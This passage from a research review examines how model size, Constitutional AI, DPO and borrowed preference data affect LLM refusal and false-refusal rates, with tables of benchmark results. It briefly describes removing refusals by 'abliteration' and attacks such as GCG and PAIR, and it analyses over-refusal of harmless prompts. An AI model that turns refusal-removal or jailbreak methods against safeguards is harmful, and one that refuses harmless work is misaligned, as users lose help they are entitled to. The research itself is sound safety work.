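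The baseline trained models to give a plain refusal to each harmful request. The paper's method, called safety reflection, added a short comment on the request before each refusal. The base model wrote these comments in one version, and GPT-4 wrote them in another. A model trained this way comments on a sensitive request before answering or refusing. When asked how to kill a Python process, the trained 7B Llama 2 first noted that this was a programming operation and then answered.

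The table gives results on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them.

| Model | Violations, plain refusals | False refusals, plain refusals | Violations, GPT-4 reflections | False refusals, GPT-4 reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 11% | 20% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 26% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
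| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 21% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 28% | 1% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 22% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 33% | 0% | 14% |

Si and colleagues concluded that larger models in families such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2 had fewer false refusals after reflection training. Their results only partly support this. The 70B Llama 2 had fewer false refusals than the 7B on XSTest, but on OR-Bench, a harder set of harmless prompts, it wrongly refused 32%, compared with 20% for the 7B. The two Gemma 2 models were within one percentage point of each other on both sets. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the 70B models refused more harmless prompts than the 8B models even after reflection training.

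The benefit from reflection grew with model size in Llama 2 and Gemma 2. On XSTest, GPT-4's reflections cut false refusals by 18 percentage points in the 7B Llama 2 and by 32 points in the 70B. The researchers suggested that larger models reason better and so make better use of the reflections, but the 70B model also had more false refusals to remove.

In the baseline, which used plain refusals, the largest model in each of the seven families answered fewer of XSTest's harmful prompts than the smallest and refused more of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The same 200 refusals seem to have made larger models more cautious.

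That is close to what Meta's result predicts. If a 70B model needs a smaller share of safety data than an 8B model, giving both the same share should leave the 70B model overcautious. It can be overcautious and still be better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Gemma 2, the baseline rates in the table imply that discrimination, $d$, rose from about 2.2 at 2B to 2.8 at 9B, while the threshold fell from about 1.2 to 1.0. The larger model refused slightly more harmless prompts, but it answered less than a quarter as many harmful ones.

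The wording of refusals in the training data can change the apparent effect of model size. *Refuse without Refusal* compares Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on the same 1,024 general and 256 safety examples. When the training answers were bare refusals, the 70B model failed to comply properly with 62% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 52% for the 8B model. When a reason followed each refusal, the failure rate was lower for the larger model, at 50% compared with 61%. When the answers gave only reasons, the rates were 25% for the 70B model and 29% for the 8B model, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of this size.

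When trained on bare refusals, the 70B model complied with none of the harmful prompts on two tests, while the 8B model complied with 2 to 3%. So the 70B model was more cautious with both harmful and harmless prompts, as it was with the plain refusals of Si and colleagues. When trained on reasons alone, the larger model did at least slightly better on all four tests, two of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones. The larger model looked worse when trained on bare refusals, which give a model the least information about which prompts to refuse.

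Adding bare refusals to the training data at a fixed model size has a similar effect to increasing the model's size. As described earlier, it sharply reduced the 8B Llama 3.1's compliance with harmless prompts. A developer who gives a small model more safety data to reduce violations may therefore also cause more false refusals. This side effect is at least partly avoidable. When the training answers gave reasons instead of refusals, compliance with harmless prompts was 71% with both 256 and 1,024 examples.

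### Larger models may respond more strongly to the data

*FalseReject* contains a third set of training runs, on base models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's first run used 12,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data. The second run added 1,300 harmless prompts that look harmful, with answers that separate the safe reading of the prompt from the unsafe one.

Without the added examples, the larger models again refused more. The 0.5B Qwen 2.5 directly refused 30% of harmless test prompts and the 7B refused 34%, while a 1B Llama refused 34% and an 8B one refused 43%. The larger models were also safer. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the 0.5B Qwen gave unsafe answers 8% of the time and the 7B less than 1%.

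With the added examples, the larger models did better on both harmless and harmful prompts. Direct refusals of harmless prompts fell to 4% in the 0.5B Qwen and to under 1% in the 7B, and unsafe answers on StrongREJECT were also rarer in the 7B. But the harmless test prompts came from the same process as the added training examples, so this is an easy test of whether the models had learned to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones in general. On OR-Bench, the 7B Qwen did better than the 0.5B, but the 8B Llama did worse than the 1B. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the paper reports identical scores for the 0.5B Qwen and the 1B Llama in both runs, which may be a copying error.

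When the same researchers trained the models on 12,000 reasoning problems with no safety examples, the effect of size reversed. On AdvBench, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 33% in the 0.5B Qwen to 68% in the 7B, and from 57% in the 1B Llama to 83% in the 8B. The larger models also directly refused fewer harmless prompts.

These runs suggest that larger models follow their fine-tuning data more closely. They become more cautious when the data contains many bare refusals and more compliant when it contains no safety examples. When it includes both requests to refuse and requests to answer, they may learn to tell the two apart better. This would explain why Meta's 70B model needed less safety data. It would also fit the law school test of Ganguli and colleagues, in which extra training steps changed the largest models most. But none of these experiments was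 designed to test this idea, and a very small model may avoid giving unsafe answers partly because its answers are incoherent.

Developers take a risk when they copy a data mix from a small model to a large one. A mix that gives an 8B model an acceptable violation rate could make a 70B model refuse far too much, and developers would not detect this by measuring the violation rate alone.

### Why released models show no clear trend

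Comparisons of released models seem to contradict the idea that size helps. *FalseReject* tested 29 of them on about 1,100 harmless prompts designed to be difficult. One language model wrote prompts that sounded harmful, another judged whether they really were, and the paper kept only prompts that at least one model in a test pool refused. Human annotators then checked the final set.

Compliance had no consistent relation to size in either the Llama 3 or the Qwen 2.5 series. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 405B with 56%. High general ability didn't guarantee a good score either, since GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half.

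These results cover only harmless prompts, so they can't distinguish a model that is good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones from a model that just rarely refuses. Mistral 7B, for instance, complied with 82% of the prompts in this test. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open-weight models, a Mistral 7B model (possibly a different version) wrongly refused almost none of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, but it also gave unsafe answers to 14% of the harmful ones. The 1B Llama may also have scored well because it is lenient.

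The audit is more useful here because it measured both errors. Models in the same family behaved similarly, with Llama models tending to refuse more and Qwen models less. The researchers inferred that developers' training objectives matter more than scale, but the difference between families fell short of statistical significance because there were so few generations to compare.

The individual OR-Bench results show what size can and can't tell us:

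| Model | False refusal rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.32% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |

In Qwen 2.5, the 32B model had fewer false refusals than the 7B model and no more violations, which is consistent with it being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 72B model showed no further improvement.

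The two Llama models differ mainly in their threshold for refusing. The 70B model had far fewer false refusals than the 8B model but many more violations, and the formula for $d$ gives similar values for both, about 4.4 for the 8B and 4.5 for the 70B. These values are rough because the margin of error on the 8B model's violation rate is as large as the rate itself. The models also come from different releases, so Meta may simply have decided to make the later one more lenient.

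Another weakness of the violation rates is that they depend on which model judges the answers. The audit's main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also graded its own answers. Across the 21 models, its false refusal rates correlated almost perfectly with those from a second judge in the Qwen family (0.99), but its violation rates correlated much less (0.36). On another benchmark, the second judge's violation rate for Llama 3.1 8B was ten times the main judge's.

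*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, ran 46 tests on 121 models. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, overall scores rose quickly with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Qwen 3.5, for example, gained 14 points between 0.8B and 4B but only 3 more by 27B. Here too, the researchers concluded that the developer's training strategy matters more than size once a model is large enough to learn complex safety behaviour.

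But the overall score averages nine areas, including privacy, code security and factual accuracy, so the 4B mark may not apply to refusal. The separate scores do plateau in Qwen 3.5. From 9B to 122B, the score for avoiding false refusals stayed between 78 and 80 out of 100, and the score for handling harmful requests between 85 and 87.

Deniz and colleagues treat the models within each family as having had the same training after pretraining, although the Qwen 3 recipe differed by size. Their clearest evidence that training matters comes from a test of robustness, not refusal. The test measures whether small changes in wording disrupt performance on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. When they compared models fine-tuned in different ways from the same base model, one method cut the robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6.

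The two kinds of evidence can be consistent. A larger model may be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, but its developer decides how much caution to train into it. Developers choose different levels of caution, sometimes for each size or release, and these differences can easily hide a modest effect of size on accuracy. An experiment like Meta's can reveal the effect because it varies the data mix at each size.

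The correlation between the two errors gives some support to this account. It would be strongly negative if released models differed only in threshold, because those with more false refusals would have fewer violations. If they differed only in discrimination, it would be positive, because weaker models would make more of both errors. In the audit of 21 models, the correlation was close to zero (−0.03). Deniz and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.22) across their models between avoiding false refusals and handling harmful requests safely. Both results would be expected if models differ in both threshold and discrimination.

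Comparing closed models can't settle the question, because their developers generally don't disclose parameter counts. Even if a system card gave refusal rates for a small and a large tier, any difference could come from size, training data or a deliberate choice of refusal threshold.

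## Why does the training sometimes fail on small models?

Harmlessness training damages some small models and leaves others just as likely to help with harmful requests as before. Researchers often blame size, and a small model may have too little capacity to learn the behaviour, but there are three other possible explanations. A weak model that writes its own training data may write bad data. The researchers may have had too few preference pairs. Or the model may have refused so rarely before preference training that there were few refusals to reinforce.

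### Constitutional AI step by step

Constitutional AI should work especially poorly on a weak model, because the model writes most of its own training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) developed the method to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, working mainly with 52-billion-parameter models.

| Step | What happens | What the model must do well |
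|---|---|---|
| Answer | A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, usually harmfully | Very little |
| Critique | The model criticises its answer under a written principle, drawn at random from 16 | Notice the harm |
| Revision | The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique | Remove the harm and write clean text |
| SFT | Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers | Nothing new, but it copies any faults in the revisions |
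| AI-labelled pairs | The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model picks the less harmful one | Write two usefully different answers, and judge them correctly |
| Preference training | Researchers train a preference model on these pairs and on human-labelled helpfulness pairs, then run reinforcement learning | Produce some good answers for the training to reward |

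Anthropic's researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 harmful prompts, which produced over 700,000 revisions. The SFT step is meant to make harmless answers common enough that reinforcement learning can reward them without a long search.

The method works only if the revision is less harmful than the answer it replaces. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this condition as $R(y_{\text{revised}}) > R(y)$, where $R$ scores how well an answer fits the principles. Even large models sometimes wrote a critique when they should have written a revision, or the reverse, until the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

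Bai and colleagues also found that critiquing an answer before revising it made small models' revisions more harmless but made little difference for large models. Larger models more often picked the better of two answers in 438 test comparisons, and reasoning step by step helped them most. A small model that has to judge its own answers is therefore at a disadvantage.

### The Llama 3 8B replication

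Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. After teaching the base model to follow instructions, Zhang had it answer prompts, critique its answers and revise them, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the final revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chose between them. Finally, Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these pairs using DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

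After training, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, was still 42%, down from 71%. The paper reports this as a 40.8% reduction, which is the relative change; the absolute drop was 29 percentage points.

Helpfulness fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades answers to two-part questions. Most of the loss came in the second part, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a drop from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first. The model also showed what Zhang calls model collapse. In some answers, it wished the user a great day over and over.

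Small models also lost general capability in Anthropic's earlier RLHF runs, but the loss of helpfulness here may have a simpler cause in the training data. Zhang describes training only on harmful prompts in both stages, which might make a large model less helpful too. Anthropic's researchers added helpful answers to the SFT data and helpfulness pairs to the preference data.

Zhang found that many revisions in the SFT data contained repeated emojis, and suggests that the collapse happened because the 8B model overfitted to this repetition and began to repeat whole sentences. Zhang also suggests that a 52B model has the capacity to avoid this. The first claim is plausible, but the study includes no run without the emojis to test it. The second has even less support, because Zhang trained no larger model. Anthropic's model may simply have written cleaner revisions.

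Large models can also become repetitive. When Bai and colleagues trained their 52B models for too long, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

Zhang's later course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, tried to fix the data by having GPT-4o-mini clean both the revisions and the answers in the preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini had to remove repeated sentences, emojis and broken endings without changing whether an answer helped or refused.

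This could have tested the emoji explanation, but the project reports only training curves. It gives no results for repetition, attack success or MT-Bench on the new model, even though Zhang had prepared tests for all three. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer had become more likely relative to the rejected one rose from 32% to 68%. The model's output distribution narrowed only slightly, which Zhang took as evidence against collapse.

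Training curves can't replace those tests, because Zhang reports that the new curves match the healthy part of the first run's, and the first run ended in collapse. The project also used nearly twice as many pairs as before and had no matching run on uncleaned data, so even if the new model turned out not to repeat itself, the cleaning might not be the reason.

### Self-critique in four models of similar size

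In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested only the critique and revision steps, using four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama. They first suppressed the models' trained refusals with "abliteration", which deletes a single direction from a network's internal activations. They then prompted each model to answer 90 harmful requests, criticise its answers and rewrite them.

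The two Llama-based models reduced harm the most. The DeepSeek version did best, and in several categories its revisions contained no harmful content. Gemma and Qwen improved much less, mainly because they failed to notice the harm in their own answers. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. In full Constitutional AI, the resulting revisions would have become training data.

Since the four models are about the same size, parameter count can't explain most of the difference. The difference might come from the model family or from the abliteration, which damaged some models more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgement where guessing gives about 50%, Qwen's score fell from 74% to 54%, while Llama 3.1 lost less than one point. Gemma lost only two points on that test but seven on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. Gemma and Qwen may therefore have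 written poor critiques because abliteration had damaged them more.

The DeepSeek version was the only one of the four trained to reason at length before answering, which Chacón Menke and Tan think may have helped. General knowledge doesn't explain the result, because that version scored by far the lowest on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

Nobody trained these models on their revisions, so the study can't show whether Constitutional AI would have made any of them safer. It does show that developers should check a model's critiques before training on the resulting revisions. A multiple-choice test of harm recognition isn't a sufficient check, because after abliteration all four models still scored fairly well on one, including the two that missed the harm in their own answers.

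### Manacá-1B: three failed attempts with DPO

The clearest case of preference training that left behaviour unchanged comes from a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three attempts to train it to refuse harmful requests with DPO, two on the model's first generation and one on its second. The model kept complying after each attempt.

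The report gives little detail on the results of the first attempt, which used pairs from an existing dataset, or the third, which used about 28,400 pairs from other developers and a second public dataset. In the second attempt, each pair contrasted a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had actually given. By the end of the longer of two runs, training accuracy was close to 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts and none of the 4 training prompts that the researchers tried.

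Those tests are very small, so the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20% despite no refusals in 16 attempts. Even a 20% rate would be poor for a model with near-perfect training accuracy.

The accuracy figure is easy to misread. In DPO it is the share of pairs in which the refusal has gained on the harmful answer since training began, so it doesn't show that the refusal is now the more likely of the two. The training logs give the size of the gain. The average reward of the refusals, which is $\beta$ times the change in log-probability, was +0.85, and the average margin over the harmful answers was 1.03. With $\beta = 0.1$:

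$$\Delta_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{0.85}{0.1} = 8.5, \qquad \Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{0.85 - 1.03}{0.1} = -1.8$$

A typical refusal became about 4,900 times as likely as before ($e^{8.5}$), and a typical harmful answer became about a sixth as likely ($e^{-1.8}$), so the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's rose by a factor of about 30,000.

A 30,000-fold improvement can be too small to make a refusal more likely than a harmful answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the starting gap between the two can be enormous. If each of 50 tokens in the refusal is half as likely as its counterpart in the harmful answer, the refusal starts out about $10^{15}$ times less likely and would still be far less likely after the improvement.

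*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) contains a proof of this limit. If the harmful answer starts out $e^c$ times as likely as the refusal, the refusal overtakes it only once the DPO loss on that pair falls below:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a starting gap of $c = 10$ requires a loss below 0.31, which is about the loss that Manacá's average margin implies. A gap of $c = 50$ requires a loss below 0.007. In that study's experiments, most of the pairs that models ranked correctly after DPO were pairs they had already ranked correctly before it.

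Even if training makes a refusal more likely than one harmful answer, the model may still comply, because there are many other ways to do so. Menezes and colleagues add that DPO compares two complete answers, whereas when a model writes freely, its first token largely determines whether it refuses. If training mostly raises the probability of the later words of a refusal, the model may never start one.

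Supervised training worked where DPO had not. The researchers fine-tuned the second-generation model on 1,539 refusals, along with helpful answers and general text. The model had refused about 1 to 3% of harmful prompts before this training. Afterwards it refused 97% of 218 harmful prompts and 9% of 184 harmless ones. An earlier version trained with much less general text had refused all 16 harmful prompts it was tested on, but also half of 34 harmless ones.

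Supervised training had also helped the first generation, on which DPO failed twice. The model card for *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, from LNCC, the Brazilian laboratory that built both generations, lists a safety recall of roughly 75%.

The DPO gradient on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, even if the refusal is still very unlikely, whereas the SFT gradient stays large until the refusal becomes likely. This probably explains the difference in results, but the comparison isn't controlled because the SFT and DPO runs used different data.

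### When DPO makes refusals less likely

Manacá's refusals became more likely, just not likely enough. As noted earlier, the DPO loss can also fall while refusals become rarer. Suppose that, with $\beta = 0.1$, training changes the log-probability of a refusal by −5 and that of the harmful answer by −25:

$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times \big(-5 - (-25)\big) = 2, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(2) \approx 0.13$$

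This run made the refusal only $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, as likely as before, even though the run looks more successful than Manacá's when judged by its loss. If the model gave that refusal 20% of the time before training, it now gives it about 0.13% of the time. The probability of the harmful answer in the pair has fallen by an even larger factor. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, other answers have become more likely. The loss doesn't control which ones, and some may be harmful.

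*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. The paper demonstrates it by training OLMo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

Their explanation is that the network represents the two answers in similar ways, so pushing one down drags the other down with it. What remains is the difference between them, and this can favour a word with a quite different meaning. For longer answers, they measure the similarity with a score called CHES:

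$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\langle H_w, H_l \rangle$ is their inner product, which is larger when they point the same way. In tests on groups of pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, training on groups with higher scores lowered the likelihood of the chosen answers more. Similarity in wording didn't predict these drops.

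Another experiment used DPO solely to make two instruction-tuned models refuse harmful prompts more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge preferred refusals. Because the models already refused most of the time, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

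Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The problem did not appear with pairs that other models wrote and people labelled.

Zhang's pairs may have had the same weakness. In the one printed example, both answers decline to admire bank robbers or describe their methods, and GPT-4o preferred the one whose excuse was that the question would take too much research. Zhang doesn't say in the paper's text how common such pairs were. But the attack success rate fell overall, so displacement can't have cancelled out the training's effect.

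Many researchers have seen chosen answers lose probability under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on it. Researchers don't agree on the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several explanations, including similarity between the chosen and rejected answers, the starting SFT model, the number of training examples and limited capacity. The one-word experiments show that the effect doesn't require limited capacity or a large dataset, though either could make it worse.

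Another proposed mechanism is the squeezing effect, in which DPO can shift probability from nearly all answers to the one the model already favoured (*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, 2026). This would be particularly bad for a model that rarely refuses harmful requests, because the answer it already favours is probably harmful.

DPO can also lower the quality of a model's refusals while it continues to refuse harmful prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse in Hausa with SFT and then applied DPO. The final model still refused every harmful prompt in the test, and its false refusal rate fell to 11%. But 94 to 95% of its refusals were low quality, whereas 32 to 45% were medium or high quality after SFT alone. The researchers point out that DPO rewards a refusal only for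 being preferable to the harmful answer, so it doesn't reward fluent Hausa.

### Which explanation fits each failure

| Failure | Too little capacity | Poor self-generated data | Too few pairs | Almost no refusals at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition in Llama 3 8B | Possible, but untested | Most likely, but also untested | Unlikely, since the faulty text was in the SFT data | Unlikely, since SFT on revisions came first |
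| Weak self-critique in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 | Doesn't explain why similar-sized Llama models did better | The critiques were poor, perhaps because of abliteration | Irrelevant, since there was no training | Doesn't explain the difference, since all four had lost their refusals |
| No change in Manacá after DPO | Unlikely, since SFT worked at the same size | Doesn't explain the failures with other developers' pairs | Possible in the second attempt, less so with 28,400 pairs | Most likely |
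| Fewer refusals in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B after DPO | Unlikely, since the larger model lost more | Most likely, since most pairs held two refusals | Unlikely, since using 5% of the pairs worked better | No, since both refused at least 74% of the time |

Model size can contribute to the four failures by affecting their other causes, but limited capacity is not the best explanation for any of them. Larger models write better revisions and judge harm more accurately, so they may produce cleaner training data for themselves. If so, a small model trained on a larger model's answers might do well despite its limited capacity.

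None of these studies repeated a failed recipe on a larger model from the same family, so they can't show that a larger model would have succeeded. Results across model sizes give little sign that larger models avoid the problem. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell by up to 0.96 in the 8B Llama, 0.69 in the 1B OLMo and 0.22 in the 2B Gemma. The largest model had the largest drop, but the three models come from different families, so these results don't establish a trend with size.

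Models of similar size can also differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. On the 218 harmful prompts that Manacá refused 97% of the time, TucanoBR's *Tucano-1b1-Instruct*, a 1.1-billion-parameter Portuguese model trained with SFT and then DPO, refused 15%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Tucano family, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and so pretrained on far more text, refused 71%. The two models' training differed in many ways, so we can't attribute the gap to any one difference, but a model with under 2 billion parameters can evidently learn to refuse most harmful requests.

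## Does preference data made for one base model work on another?

Developers of a new base model usually reuse a public preference dataset instead of collecting new pairs. The answers in these datasets came from other developers' older models. Two of the three attempts on Manacá used such pairs and left the model as compliant as before, but we can't judge from one small model how often that happens. Since 2025, several groups have trained a range of models on the same pairs, and the results vary widely.

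### One dataset on several models

Most of this evidence comes from papers that propose a replacement for DPO and run plain DPO as a baseline. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four base models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with the same settings for each. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) first gave four base models SFT on general and safety examples, then trained them on pairs from BeaverTails, a closely related dataset. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, with a different learning rate for each.

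The table shows their results for plain DPO only. The researchers ran these baselines themselves and had less reason to tune them than to tune their own methods, so plain DPO may be able to do somewhat better with more tuning.

| Study and safety test | Model | Violations before DPO | Violations after DPO | Side effects of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts | Pythia 2.8B | 73% | 57% | Not reported |
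| | Llama 3.2 3B | 67% | 11% | Many false refusals |
| | Llama 3 8B | 68% | 27% | Not reported |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 21% | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues, average over reworded harmful prompts | Llama 2 7B | 26% | 9% | MMLU 43.8% to 41.5% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 1% | MMLU 52.0% to 50.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 1% | MMLU 60.5% to 58.0% |
| | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 30% | 4% | MMLU 48.3% to 41.5% |
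| Zhao and colleagues, StrongREJECT | Qwen 2 7B Instruct | 19% | 16% | General average 57.5%, unchanged |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 53% | 30% | General average 50.5% to 48.8% |
| | Vicuna 7B | 32% | 21% | General average 39.1% to 39.5% |

The studies use different tests and judges, so only rows from the same study are comparable. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, the two Llama models started with almost the same violation rate, but the 3B model ended at 11% and the 8B at 27%. Pythia, which is nearly the same size as the 3B Llama, ended at 57%. Parameter count alone doesn't explain these differences.

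Qwen's improvement looks small in percentage points partly because its rate of harmful answers started at 32%. Odds give a fairer comparison. DPO divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 16 in the 3B Llama, 6 in the 8B Llama, 2.1 in Pythia and 1.8 in Qwen, so Qwen still improved least. With a second judge, the effect was also largest in the 3B Llama, but it was similar across the other three models.

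Pythia is an older model pretrained on far less text, which may be why plain DPO improved it so little. It was still able to learn from this dataset, since training on the same pairs with a modified loss lowered its violation rate to 13%.

The comparison depends on which checkpoint DPO started from. Liu and colleagues also trained the four models with SFT to imitate the chosen answers, and all four then had violation rates between 69% and 71%. For Qwen, this was more than double the pretrained model's rate. Imitating chosen answers that are themselves harmful can make a fairly safe model about as harmful as the data. Liu and colleagues describe all the methods as starting from the same base checkpoint, which suggests that DPO began from the pretrained models, as the table assumes. If it began from the SFT models instead, as is more usual, Qwen's violation rate fell by 50 points rather than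 12.

Using the same settings for every model isn't necessarily a fair test of the data either. Hu and colleagues varied the learning rate for their own version of DPO on the 3B Llama. The attack success rate was 7.6% at $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and 0.6% at $10^{-6}$. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$ it rose again to 6.9%, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 26%, about the level of guessing. A fixed learning rate could easily be too low for one base model and about right for another, which would make the data look better suited to the second.

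### Gains that depend on the kind of attack

Compliance also varied widely between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. After plain DPO, the two Llama 3 models in the study by Hu and colleagues complied with under 2% of harmful prompts translated into other languages. Llama 2 still complied with 26% and Mistral with 13%, although both had become fairly safe against prompts in English. The study's modified training reduced Llama 2's rate on translated prompts to 4%, which suggests that weak multilingual pretraining was not the only cause. That training also used different preference pairs and SFT with written reasoning, so we can't tell which change helped.

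Zhao and colleagues trained Vicuna and Mistral with DPO on the same dataset and got opposite results on GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful prompt. GCG's success rate fell from 25% to 9% on Vicuna but rose from 23% to 35% on Mistral. However, Mistral became much more resistant to PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR's success rate on Mistral fell from 68% to 28%. These tests used only 25 and 50 starting prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a developer who tested Mistral against only one of the attacks would have reached the wrong conclusion.

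The drop in MMLU accuracy after DPO also varied between models in the runs by Hu and colleagues. It was one to three points in the Llama models and seven in Mistral. The Mistral figure needs checking, because the paper reports exactly the same accuracy and spread after DPO for Mistral and Llama 2, which may be a copying error.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested the broadest set of base models. They gave eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each from a different family, the same SFT and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF. In the pooled results, plain DPO made the models much safer but also increased false refusals and lowered the quality of ordinary answers. Some of DPO's apparent transfer between families may therefore reflect a greater readiness to refuse rather than better judgement of harm. The other three studies can't rule this out because they report little or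 nothing about false refusals after plain DPO.

### Pairs borrowed from one other model

A dataset that improves a model might still work less well than pairs made for that model. Hu and colleagues tested this with their own version of DPO, which weights a model's written reasoning and its final answer separately. They had Llama 2 7B write five answers to each harmful prompt, had another language model score the answers for harm, and kept pairs with clearly different scores. They then trained three other models on these pairs and compared the results with those from training each model on its own pairs.

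| Model | Attack success before | With pairs from Llama 2 7B | With its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The borrowed pairs gave the two Llama models about 80% of the improvement that their own pairs did, and gave Mistral about 60%. This difference is consistent with the family of the model that wrote the pairs mattering somewhat, though a single Mistral model isn't enough to establish that. All three models scored one or two points higher on MMLU with borrowed pairs.

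The penalty for training the 3B Llama on borrowed pairs may not be real. The researchers normally trained this model at twice the learning rate they used for the others. When they trained it on its own pairs at the lower rate, its attack success rate was 1.85%, the same as with borrowed pairs, and its MMLU accuracy was almost identical. They don't specify which rate they used for the borrowed pairs. If it was the lower one, the borrowed pairs were as good as the model's own.

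At least for these models, a developer who reuses another model's preference pairs seems to lose little. But both answers in each of these pairs came from the same model. Many datasets instead pair a strong model's answer with a weaker model's, and training on those gives much worse results.

### Seven sources of pairs, six base models

Wang and colleagues varied the source of the pairs while keeping the prompts the same. After giving their six base models the same SFT, they trained each one with DPO for three passes over 10,000 pairs, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They had seven ways of choosing the answers:

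- The model wrote several answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.
- A reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by all six models.
- The pool also included GPT-4o and four larger open models, for 11 in total.
- Both answers came from the original dataset, with its human labels.
- GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer, and the model's own answer was the rejected one.
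- A larger open model wrote the chosen answer, and the model's own answer was again the rejected one.
- The chosen answer came from the dataset, and the model's own answer was the rejected one.

The table gives attack success on 100 AdvBench prompts. As described earlier, only the worst of GPT-4o's five harmfulness grades counts as a success.

| Chosen / rejected | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
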